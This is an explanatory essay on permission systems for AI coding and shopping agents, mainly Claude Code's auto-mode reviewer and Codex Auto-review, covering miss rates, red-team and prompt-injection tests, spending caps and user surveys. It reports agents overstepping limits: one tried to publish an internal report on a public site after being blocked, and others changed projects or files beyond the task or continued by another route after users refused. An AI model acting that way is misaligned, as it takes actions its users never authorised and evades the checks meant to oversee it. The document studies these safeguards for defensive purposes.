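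The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into approving something. It also doesn't receive web pages or file contents, because attackers can plant instructions there for the agent to follow (prompt injection). A separate filter scans that material and warns the agent about anything suspicious. But these restrictions also leave the reviewer without some facts it needs. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some of the missing facts. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, the program checks whether there is any and tells the reviewer.

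By default, the reviewer treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. The reviewer's default rules block sending sensitive data to outside services, running freshly downloaded code, changing live systems, mass-deleting data in cloud storage and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. They allow the agent to install software that the project already lists and upload its changes to the project's own repository. Users can usually authorise a risky action by naming it. But Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an external destination, so a user who wants that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

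After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. In one incident at Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. It resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Users can't change either limit, but they can open a list of recent blocks and retry a blocked action by approving it themselves.

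### From opt-in preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan. Users had to turn it on, and Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments. It became generally available on 10 July. On 14 August, less than five months after the preview began, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported that day. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) dates the later extension to every plan to version 2.1.283.

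The company had tested it heavily in between. It also kept the defaults that users had already chosen, although it asked some of them once about switching. Anyone can leave auto mode with a keyboard shortcut or a menu, and administrators can remove it for a whole organisation. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on the same three plans the following week. The evidence for this step is thinner because the test results in the August announcement cover only Claude Code. A reviewer with a good record on software commands may do worse at judging whether a message to a stranger reveals too much.

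### Auto-review in Codex

*Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026) explains that OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, is opt-in. It relies mainly on the sandbox, since the agent can act freely inside it and the reviewer handles only requests to cross its boundary. The table compares the two systems, using Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
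|---|---|---|
| Starting state | On by default | Off until the user selects it |
| Runs without the reviewer | Reading, most edits in the project folder, actions under narrow allow rules | Whatever the sandbox and the user's rules already permit |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages, project instructions, most tool calls | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results |
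| What the agent learns after a block | Usually a fixed notice | The reviewer's reasons |
| Limit on blocks | Three in a row or twenty in a session, then prompts return | Three in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews, then the agent's turn ends |

OpenAI's reviewer gets more evidence and can occasionally look up missing facts, but it reads text that an attacker or the agent may have written. When Anthropic tried giving its own reviewer the agent's messages and the results of tool calls, the reviewer performed worse on overreach, meaning actions that go beyond the task the user gave.

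Trębacz and colleagues draw on 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use to illustrate how an automated reviewer reduces interruptions. The sandbox covered 9,280 of them. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have needed a person's approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After four refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

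### How many dangerous actions get through

A reviewer can let a dangerous action through (a miss) or block a safe one (a false alarm). Anthropic's March post reports both rates for auto mode. The false-alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. Because 52 cases is a small sample, the true miss rate for overreach could be from about 9% to 30%.

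These rates depend on how strict Anthropic chose to make the reviewer, a choice that sets the level of risk for every user. The reviewer first runs a fast check that errs towards blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders the flagged actions. The fast check alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overreach cases, but its false-alarm rate was 8.5%. At that rate, a session would typically reach the twenty-block limit after about 235 safe actions, compared with 5,000 with both stages.

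Buchak's principle for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown would favour the stricter setting. In her example, the driver of a carpool needs everyone's permission to set off with broken seatbelts, but not to fix them and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that excessive caution also makes people miss out on gains. With coding agents, it could reduce safety too, if the returning prompts led users to switch to bypass mode.

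The formula for when to ask shows what a 17% miss rate means for one user. A reviewer that misses a fraction *m* of dangerous actions reduces the average loss from *p* × *L* to *m* × *p* × *L*. Compared with prompting a perfectly attentive user, at a cost of *c* each time, the reviewer is the better choice when

*m* × *p* × *L* < *c*.

With the reviewer, a 1% chance of losing $500 leaves an average loss of 0.17 × $5 = $0.85, so the $0.50 prompt is cheaper. For a 1% chance of losing $100, the average loss is $0.17, so the reviewer is cheaper. The two cost the same when *p* × *L* is about $2.94. False alarms hardly affect the result, even if each takes as long as a prompt, because only one in 250 safe actions triggers one.

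Real users also miss things, and a user who misses a larger share than the reviewer does is worse off with prompts, whatever the stakes. Anthropic says auto mode did better than 1,053 paid testers, and fewer of its flagged sessions contained serious unintended harm. But Anthropic accepts in its March post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then spent two weeks testing the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared its successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer. Apollo then tested the new version with attacks Anthropic had never seen. On these, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but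 this includes attacks Anthropic had used to make the improvements. The result on unseen attacks is therefore better evidence that the reviewer improved in general. Neither result estimates the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were far more malicious than what the agent does unprompted.

Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, compared Claude Code and Codex in July. It prepared 72 prompt-injection scenarios and ran each ten times against every configuration.

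| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

Claude Code did better overall, but this result is a poor measure of the reviewers. Fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's models even without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's model by about 70%, which is stronger evidence that a reviewer can help. The test also left out both companies' browser safeguards, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

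### Requests that leave room for doubt

In most of the misses Anthropic examined from its own test of auto mode, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission. Anthropic hadn't found a change to the reviewer's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

Ji, Li and colleagues tested this weakness independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). Their benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to touch, and similar items nearby belonged to other people or systems. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode and checked all 253 actions that changed something. Of the 142 unsafe actions, auto mode let 115 through, a miss rate of 81.0%.

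The reviewer never saw 93 of the actions, which was part of the problem. They were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows because programmers can inspect and undo them later. In these tests, though, some of those files recorded the state of running systems. Of the 160 actions the reviewer did see, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. More explicit requests didn't clearly reduce the misses. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% in bypass mode, a gain of about four tasks in 128.

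Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their cases to fall at the edge of what the user had authorised. They tested one model in April, ran each request once and used another model to grade the actions, although a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 grades. Anthropic has since added rules against some of these failures, such as changes to a shared cluster that go beyond the item the user named. But file edits inside the project folder still skip the reviewer, as *Shall We Approve?* (2026) noted in October.

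If the 70.3% rate applied to a user's own requests, the break-even point would fall from $2.94 to about $0.71. Automated review is therefore a poor fit when a request is vague and mistakes are expensive. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions, so the agent may be less likely to ask what the user meant.

### Closed reviewers and interested providers

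Users may want to know how an automated reviewer makes its decisions. In Claude Code's auto mode, they can print the default rules but can't inspect the reviewer itself. In most sessions since version 2.1.208, when the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives only the message "Blocked by classifier". *Ajar* (2026), an independent study of agent safeguards, had to test auto mode from inside Claude Code because Anthropic hasn't released auto mode's source code. It could score the reviewer only on actions the agent proposed. OpenAI publishes Auto-review's code and policy and returns the reasons for each refusal, so secrecy is an objection to Anthropic's design rather than to automated review in general.

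A shared reviewer also repeats its mistakes across users. Careless users overlook different things on different days, but a gap in auto mode is present in every session, so an attacker who finds it can use it against many people. Improvements also reach all users, as they did after Apollo's test. Until a gap is fixed, safeguards that don't depend on the reviewer's judgement limit the damage. Anthropic applies users' deny and ask rules before the reviewer, and OpenAI runs its own Codex agents inside a sandbox with a managed list of network destinations.

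The provider also benefits when its agents stop less often. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly by reporting that users on its business plans who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes for review. Adopters may already have been the heavier users, so auto mode may not have caused the difference, but the figure still shows a commercial reason to prefer fewer prompts. Providers also have reason to be cautious, because a provider that takes over the user's job of checking actions has more to lose from a serious mistake. Its position becomes closer to Google's in a 2016 crash that Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss, in which a Google self-driving car hit a bus. The passenger had no supervisory role, and Google accepted some of the responsibility.

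Anthropic also paid for the Trajectory Labs comparison, and it announced both that result and Apollo's. Because the attacks were kept secret from Anthropic, it couldn't tune the reviewer to them, but it still decided what to commission and what to publish. It did publish unflattering numbers, including the 17%. OpenAI reports that Auto-review missed 9.7% of overreach cases, but its cases were artificial and Anthropic's were real, so users can't tell from these figures which reviewer is safer. Savers can compare retirement funds because the rules make every plan report returns over the same periods. Users choosing between these reviewers have no equivalent, since each company chose its own test.

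## The case for choice within fixed limits

Under an intermediate view of who should control AI agents, users would have a limited choice, as savers do in workplace retirement plans. Users would decide how much risk the agent takes and how often it checks with them, within fixed limits that no autonomy setting can remove.

The argument for this view is that users and providers know different things. A user knows whether losing $50 would matter this month, while a provider knows that its agents occasionally try to alter a live database. Users can therefore make the everyday choices, and fixed limits can prevent the rare, severe losses that few people would knowingly risk. Someone still has to decide which setting users start on, how far they can change it and which options to leave out.

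### Seven ways to divide the choice

Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven ways for developers and users to share control over an agent's attitude to risk. The table orders them from most to least user control and shows how each might work for the agent selling a keyboard.

| Arrangement | How the agent might sell the keyboard |
|---|---|
| Pure deference | It studies the user's past sales and does what the user would do, even if that means posting the keyboard before the money arrives. |
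| Deference with guardrails | It copies the user in the same way, but never posts anything before the money arrives. |
| Partly adjustable default | It starts out risk-neutral and becomes slightly more cautious after the user turns down a few doubtful buyers. |
| Calibration to a group | It asks for the user's age and occupation, then takes the risks that such people usually take. |
| Menu of fixed agents | The user picks a careful, standard or bold seller, and the developer decides how each one behaves. |
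| Fixed, but different by domain | The developer makes it cautious with a $500 keyboard and bolder with a $5 cable. The user can't change either. |
| One fixed profile | It has the same attitude to risk for every user and every sale. |

The intermediate view covers guardrails, adjustable defaults and menus. Calibration to a group gives the user no choice, though it may feel personal, and it can be badly wrong about individuals. Most participants in Holt and Laury's experiment were students, yet their attitudes to risk differed widely.

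Guardrails and adjustable defaults both require the agent to learn its user's attitude to risk, which is difficult. Researchers often measure this attitude by asking people to choose between hypothetical lotteries. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that the results depend too much on the sums, the probabilities and the context. A model trained on them would probably learn quirks of the test and then make choices the user dislikes. People's general descriptions of their willingness to take risks are cruder but more reliable. They aren't precise enough to determine what an agent should do about a particular buyer, but they are enough to sort users into the few broad groups a menu requires.

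Coding agents already combine several of these arrangements. Users choose a permission mode from a menu and can adjust it with standing rules, but a few restrictions apply in every mode.

### Choosing the default

A new user hasn't told the agent anything about their attitude to risk. For such cases, Buchak proposes assuming that the person has the most cautious attitude a reasonable person could have. Once the decision-maker learns the person's real attitude, they should use that instead.

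Buchak's example is an acquaintance with a sore shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and would slightly ease a pulled muscle. People could reasonably choose either treatment for themselves, but Buchak thinks they should give the acquaintance ice, because "it might have been a pulled muscle" is a good excuse for failing to relieve a spasm, while "it might have been a spasm" is a poor excuse for causing intense pain. Buchak would apply heat if a pulled muscle were very unlikely, so the principle doesn't require extreme caution.

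Clatterbuck and colleagues object that lost opportunities count too. A financial planner who is more cautious than the client makes a loss less likely, but also deprives the client of a chance at higher returns. Future income is the same kind of good as past income, so the client has grounds to complain about either a loss or a missed gain. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to choosing between two tuberculosis tests. One wrongly flags 1% of healthy people and misses 10% of sick ones, while the other wrongly flags 10% of healthy people and misses 1% of sick ones. Which test is better depends on which mistake is worse, and they think Buchak's principle already assumes a strong aversion to losses.

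For approval prompts, the cost of each mistake can be estimated. When the chance of a loss was 1% and a prompt cost $0.50, the cautious, neutral and bold users wanted the agent to start asking at about $25, $50 and $100. If the cautious user is as cautious as a reasonable person can be, Buchak's principle sets the default at $25. A bold user buying something for $30 then gets an unwanted prompt. Avoiding the risk is worth about $0.15 to them, so the $0.50 prompt leaves them $0.35 worse off. If the default is $100 instead, a cautious user buying something for $90 gets no prompt. Avoiding that risk is worth about $1.79 to them, so missing the $0.50 prompt leaves them $1.29 worse off.

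An unwanted prompt only interrupts the user, while the harm from a missing prompt grows with the size of the purchase. This supports a cautious default even for someone who rejects Buchak's moral argument, unless small purchases greatly outnumber large ones.

Asking the user for approval has a larger downside when the opportunity may be gone before they answer. Suppose a buyer offers $450 for the keyboard at two in the morning, then buys another one before the seller answers the agent's prompt. The seller loses the sale as well as $0.50 worth of attention. For decisions like this, the agent could ask in advance whether it may accept offers above a certain price overnight.

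An agent can start from a default and learn more about the user's attitude to risk as it works. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, the agent could tell the user that the result had, say, a 20% chance and ask whether to keep making such decisions. They expect the answer to reveal more about the user's attitude to risk than a rating of the result would. But the timing could distort the answer, because someone who has just lost money may ask for more caution than they will want a month later.

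### How wide the range should be

Some options may be too reckless for a developer to offer. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an investment assistant that puts all of a client's money into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies. The client would probably lose everything but would have a tiny chance of making billions. They doubt that a developer could responsibly offer this option, but they don't think a single rule can determine which options are too reckless, because that depends on the stakes and the kind of task.

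A retirement plan removes the extreme options for everyone, whereas the rules for financial advisers take account of each client. MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, requires firms that give investment advice to find out a client's risk tolerance and, separately, their ability to bear losses. The firms' recommendations must suit both.

The distinction also matters for agents. Suppose two users each set a spending cap of $500, and one has $600 in the bank while the other has $60,000. They may be equally willing to take risks, but only the second could easily pay the rent after losing the full $500. Under an adviser's approach, the cap could be no higher than the smaller of what the user is willing to lose and what they can afford to lose. The agent could ask during setup how much the user can afford to lose. Some users would refuse to answer or would exaggerate,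 and checking their bank balance would give the provider more private information.

These rules mainly restrict what the firm recommends. MiFID II usually lets a client who wants a complicated product without advice buy it after a warning. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a similar division of responsibility, in which an adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency but has no duty to help. An AI agent may both suggest a purchase and carry it out, so a provider could use a different rule for each role. The agent would never propose a $2,000 laptop to someone who can't afford it, but it would buy one after a warning if that person asked.

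### Whether to offer full autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against building the most autonomous kind of agent, so that no user could choose it. The paper ranks agents by how much of a program the language model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At successively higher levels, it chooses between paths in the program, which tools to use, and which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance.

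Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research and product marketing to consider how greater autonomy affects 14 values. They found that it can bring benefits, such as saving users time, but also increases the risks to privacy, security and safety. At lower levels of autonomy, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can take precautions such as blocking it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could create security breaches that the developers didn't foresee. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit that would justify giving up this control. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

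The false alarm is a good reason to keep people involved in decisions that could start a nuclear war, but it has little relevance to selling a keyboard. The value-by-value analysis is more relevant, although it is an argument about what could go wrong and doesn't measure how often that happens.

Much also depends on the definition of full autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of how researchers classify and test agents, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. But coding agents write and run new code every day, so whether Mitchell and colleagues' definition covers them depends on the constraints around them. An agent in a sandbox with no internet access can write any code without reaching anything outside. The same agent in bypass mode, on a laptop logged in to the user's accounts, is much closer to what Mitchell and colleagues oppose.

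Feng and colleagues' essay contains a reply to this argument, though they don't present it as one. They define a fully autonomous agent as one whose user can only watch and press an emergency off-switch. They agree that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they describe two exceptions. The information may be so complex that a person who steps in adds mistakes, or the agent may work in a closed environment where its actions can't affect the outside world. Mitchell and colleagues could accept the second exception, since a closed environment constrains the agent in advance. The harder case is an agent that acts in the outside world on information its user can't follow. The user's approval then adds little protection, but the power to stop the agent may still be valuable.

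Feng and colleagues also propose setting the upper limit separately for each agent. An outside body would certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence of how it involves its user, and the body would run its own tests. If the agent later gained a new tool, such as the ability to change a database, the developer would have to renew the certification.

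### How a spending cap works

A spending cap is among the easiest fixed limits to enforce, because the payment system can apply it without trusting the agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for purchases by agents. The user can approve the final basket in person or set conditions in advance and leave. As AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* explains, a purchase with the user absent works as follows:

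1. The agent drafts two "open mandates", digital documents that state what it may buy and how it may pay.
2. The user reviews and approves them on a screen that no language model controls. The approved mandates carry a digital signature, so nobody can alter them unnoticed.
3. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs "closed mandates" for that exact order and payment.
4. The merchant checks that the order meets the user's conditions. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment, as does the card network where one is involved. These checks must run in ordinary code, without a language model.

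The conditions can include a maximum price, a list of permitted sellers, a limit on how often the agent may pay and a total budget. In an example from AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the user allows the agent to spend up to $200 at one shop within an hour, and the agent makes a $199 purchase. A request for $201 would fail the check regardless of the agent's reasons.

Mastercard has developed a related system with Google called Verifiable Intent. According to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins, AP2 defines how a user's permission is expressed and shared, and Verifiable Intent lets banks, card networks and merchants check what the user approved. Mastercard says retailers can use the record of that approval to judge whether a more autonomous purchase needs further confirmation. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces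 Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*, Mastercard planned to build the system into Agent Pay, its programme for purchases by agents. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop common standards, starting from Google's and Mastercard's contributions.

A spending cap is useful because users rarely know how likely their agent is to make a mistake. If the agent can spend at most $200 in total, the user can't lose more than $200 through its payments, even if every purchase is a mistake. To choose the cap, users only need to know how much they can afford to lose.

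This works only if the cap covers the total. A cap of $50 per purchase allows a loss of $600 over twelve purchases, and if the number of purchases is unlimited, so is the possible loss. AP2 therefore has a separate budget condition, which requires the party checking the payment to keep a running total. The user also has to add up the budgets of all active mandates, since two mandates of $200 allow a loss of $400.

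Even a total budget doesn't ensure that the agent buys the right thing. According to a copy of the Verifiable Intent project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, the system enforces the amount, payee and merchant, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are informational and not enforced. An agent could therefore buy shoes in the wrong size from a permitted shop at a permitted price.

A spending cap also doesn't prevent losses that involve no payment. An agent that sells a $500 keyboard for $5 hasn't spent any money, so the seller needs a minimum price instead. The cap also doesn't apply if the agent gives out the user's address, deletes their photos or sends an insulting email. Limits on quantity can help with some of these. A rule that the agent may delete at most 20 files a day limits the damage much as a budget does, though one of the 20 could be the only copy of a thesis. A quantity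 limit can't protect a home address, because a single message is enough to reveal it.

### Who sets the limits

Providers set some fixed limits in the software around the model. For example, Claude Code still protects the home folder in bypass mode, and OpenAI requires approval for every purchase by its Dots. Claude Code's auto mode bans sending secrets outside, but this isn't a fixed limit for someone working alone, since they can switch to another mode.

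Providers also train limits into the model. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases that no user can turn off. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027. Training can make a model unlikely to attempt a forbidden action but can't guarantee that it never will, so the most serious limits also need a check outside the model.

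Employers can narrow the range further. According to Anthropic, administrators can set the default mode for a whole organisation and add actions that auto mode's reviewer must block even if an employee asks for them. Garner Health used these managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a more general system designed at ExxonMobil, where they work. Reviewers first rate what an agent is able to do on a five-level scale, which determines the most autonomy it could have. They then choose an "allowed autonomy level", also from one to five, by asking whether the company can accept the risk:

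| Allowed level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out a single task when someone calls it | Run the work themselves |
| 2 | Give advice | Make the decisions and carry them out |
| 3 | Carry out several steps, with approval or a way to undo or contain mistakes | Supervise |
| 4 | Pursue a goal without approval for each step | Set goals and constraints, and handle exceptions |
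| 5 | Run operations within approved policies | Set the policies |

If the risk is too high even at level 1, the company shouldn't use the agent until someone has redesigned it. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to stay at levels 1 to 3. The risk depends largely on whether people can undo a mistake. They can usually reverse a coding agent's changes to a shared project, but not commands an agent has sent to a chemical plant. The same agent may therefore have a different limit in each department, whatever its users prefer.

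Laws can set limits that apply to every product. EU payment rules, for example, generally require a bank to verify the payer's identity before an online payment. Banks may skip this for payments of up to €30, but only until those payments reach a certain total value or number. An agent may therefore have to ask its user to confirm a purchase that both the user and the provider would have allowed without confirmation.

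### When limits drive users away

Limits protect only people who keep using the product. Someone who finds an agent too restrictive might switch to one with no limits and end up in more danger.

How serious this is depends on how many people switch and how much riskier the alternative is. Suppose users of an agent lose $10 a year each on average, and a new limit would reduce this to $2. A rival product without limits would cost them $30. If a fraction *q* of the users switch, the average loss becomes

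2 × (1 − *q*) + 30 × *q* = 2 + 28*q*.

This is less than $10 if fewer than about 29% of users leave. If the rival's users lost $100 a year instead, the limit would do more harm than good once about 8% of users had switched.

Some evidence suggests that restrictions can push people towards riskier settings. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. But this brief account comes from a company promoting auto mode, and it concerns frequent prompts within one product. It doesn't show that people change products to avoid a limit they rarely reach. Someone who has to answer fifty prompts a day has much more reason to switch than someone whose agent refuses to delete the home folder.

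Providers can therefore lose fewer users by fixing limits only for actions that are very harmful and that few people want. They can also offer a safer place for risky work, such as a sandbox where the agent can work without permission prompts. When many users want a dangerous option, a limit outside the product is harder to avoid than one inside it. For example, if a card network refuses payments above the user's signed budget, whichever agent makes them, the user can't get around the limit by switching to another agent that uses the same card.

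## Do users' settings match the risks they face?

Users' settings don't always reflect an informed preference. Some users misjudge how likely a loss is. Others know the odds but misunderstand what the setting allows. Still others have no settled preference and would choose differently next week.

A misjudged risk can matter more than a difference in attitude. Suppose the keyboard seller is the user who turned off the $0.50 prompts, and did so because they thought the chance of a $500 loss was 0.05% when it was really 1%. Even the cautious user from the earlier comparison would be indifferent to the prompts if the chance were 0.05%, while even the bold user would want them at 1%. The three users' approval thresholds differed by a factor of four because of their attitudes, but the seller's estimate is off by a factor of twenty.

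Experience corrects such a belief slowly. If each action has a 1% chance of causing a loss, about 37% of sellers (0.99¹⁰⁰) would get through their first 100 actions without one and see no sign that they had the odds wrong. Users may also never notice some losses, such as a leaked password.

### What Claude Code users had chosen by June 2026

When Anthropic announced in August that auto mode would become the default, it also reported how people had configured Claude Code as of June. At that time, Claude Code asked before most actions by default, so people with looser settings had usually chosen them. Of active command-line users, 49.5% had written a rule allowing some shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer). Anthropic adds that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run any code the agent writes. It calls the two kinds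 of rule essentially equivalent in practice.

The wording suggests that both percentages are shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who had written a rule had in effect let the agent run any code. If they are shares of users who had written a rule, about half had done this. The share of users with a shell rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, but this figure combines a drastic choice with a fairly mild one.

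Many people gave the agent a lot of freedom, but some of them may have been right to. An agent on a disposable virtual machine can do little damage, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the bypass sessions ran on one. In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026), 82.2% of software practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The 25% is also a share of sessions, so people who start many sessions count for more. Auto mode didn't become generally available until July, so many users in June had few milder ways to stop the prompts.

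The survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) doesn't support the idea that developers who give agents more freedom usually contain them better. In August and September, 203 developers rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work, and reported which safeguards they used, such as restricting the agent's access. None of the 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard showed a significant association. However, a survey of this size could miss a weak link, and it relies on self-reports.

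How much autonomy agents got depended much more on the developer than on the work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and average differences between activities for only 2.1%. Most of the rest was unexplained, and some of it may reflect individual developers treating activities differently. On average, developers were a little more cautious where mistakes could be serious, with 39% giving agents high autonomy in security and compliance work, compared with 53% in testing. Large differences between people would appear if some were bolder than others, but also if some underestimated the risk, or chose one setting for the whole session and never changed it.

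Hearing about the dangers doesn't seem to be enough to make people careful. In the same survey, 73% of developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of these, 70% said they often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. However, a developer who reads a news story about a leaked password learns that leaks happen, but not how often. The survey didn't test whether people would change their settings if they learned the odds.

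### Settings that allow more than users expect

Even a user who knows exactly how often agents make mistakes can allow far more than they meant to. For example, someone who only wants the agent to run tests without asking might allow every command beginning with "python", and be surprised when the agent uses one to delete a file.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, who described similar surprises. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another gave an agent full permission and found extra files and an altered README, the document that introduces a project. Both agents acted within their permissions, which allowed more than the task the users had in mind.

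Refusals can be just as ambiguous. A third interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let users distinguish between "don't read my password file" and "don't do anything that requires my password".

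Users may overestimate how well they understand their agents. In the survey, 73.0% of practitioners said they fully understood what their agents were doing, yet 62.6% doubted whether agents did what they claimed. In the interviews, where participants had to explain their understanding in detail, almost half described it as partial or absent.

People recruited without regard to software experience also struggle to judge what an agent needs. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 American adults to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data for tasks such as booking travel or preparing taxes. For each piece of data, they could choose "always share", "never share", or yes or no for that occasion only. In five questions, the assistant also asked for data the task didn't require,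 and the researchers warned participants that this could happen.

No participant made the appropriate choice every time, and only 18.7% did so for at least nine out of ten kinds of data. Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they correctly saw that it wasn't. A provider could prevent some of this oversharing by explaining why the agent requests the data.

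### Trust or complacency

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

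Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's staff seem to have benefited from stepping in less. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

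People also appear to trust an agent less when it makes visible mistakes. In the study by Wu, Yang and colleagues, 17.2% of participants never chose "always share" when the assistant asked only for data it needed, compared with 25.6% when it also asked for unnecessary data.

The other reading is that experienced users have become complacent. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps pass without intervening. Part of the rise in interruptions may also come from the change of setting itself, because users who turn off approval prompts can no longer refuse an action beforehand and can only interrupt the agent.

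The reasons for interrupting matter more than the number of interruptions. According to Anthropic, users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic doesn't list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Dangerous commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, but a user who interrupts often may still be watching the quality of the work and miss a command that leaks a password.

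In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of users said they paid less attention to permission requests than they used to. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

Anthropic's curve doesn't distinguish between the two readings, and it may not show individual users changing their behavior. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before the study appeared, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been bolder from the start, and people who had a bad experience may have quit. A better test would be to check whether experienced users loosen their settings most for the work that agents do most reliably.

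Some users are probably too cautious. Anthropic argues that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete half of the tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, but in practice only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes. Anthropic accepts that these numbers aren't directly comparable, because METR measures how long a task would take a person. Users also have good reason to keep checking a model that fails half of such tasks.

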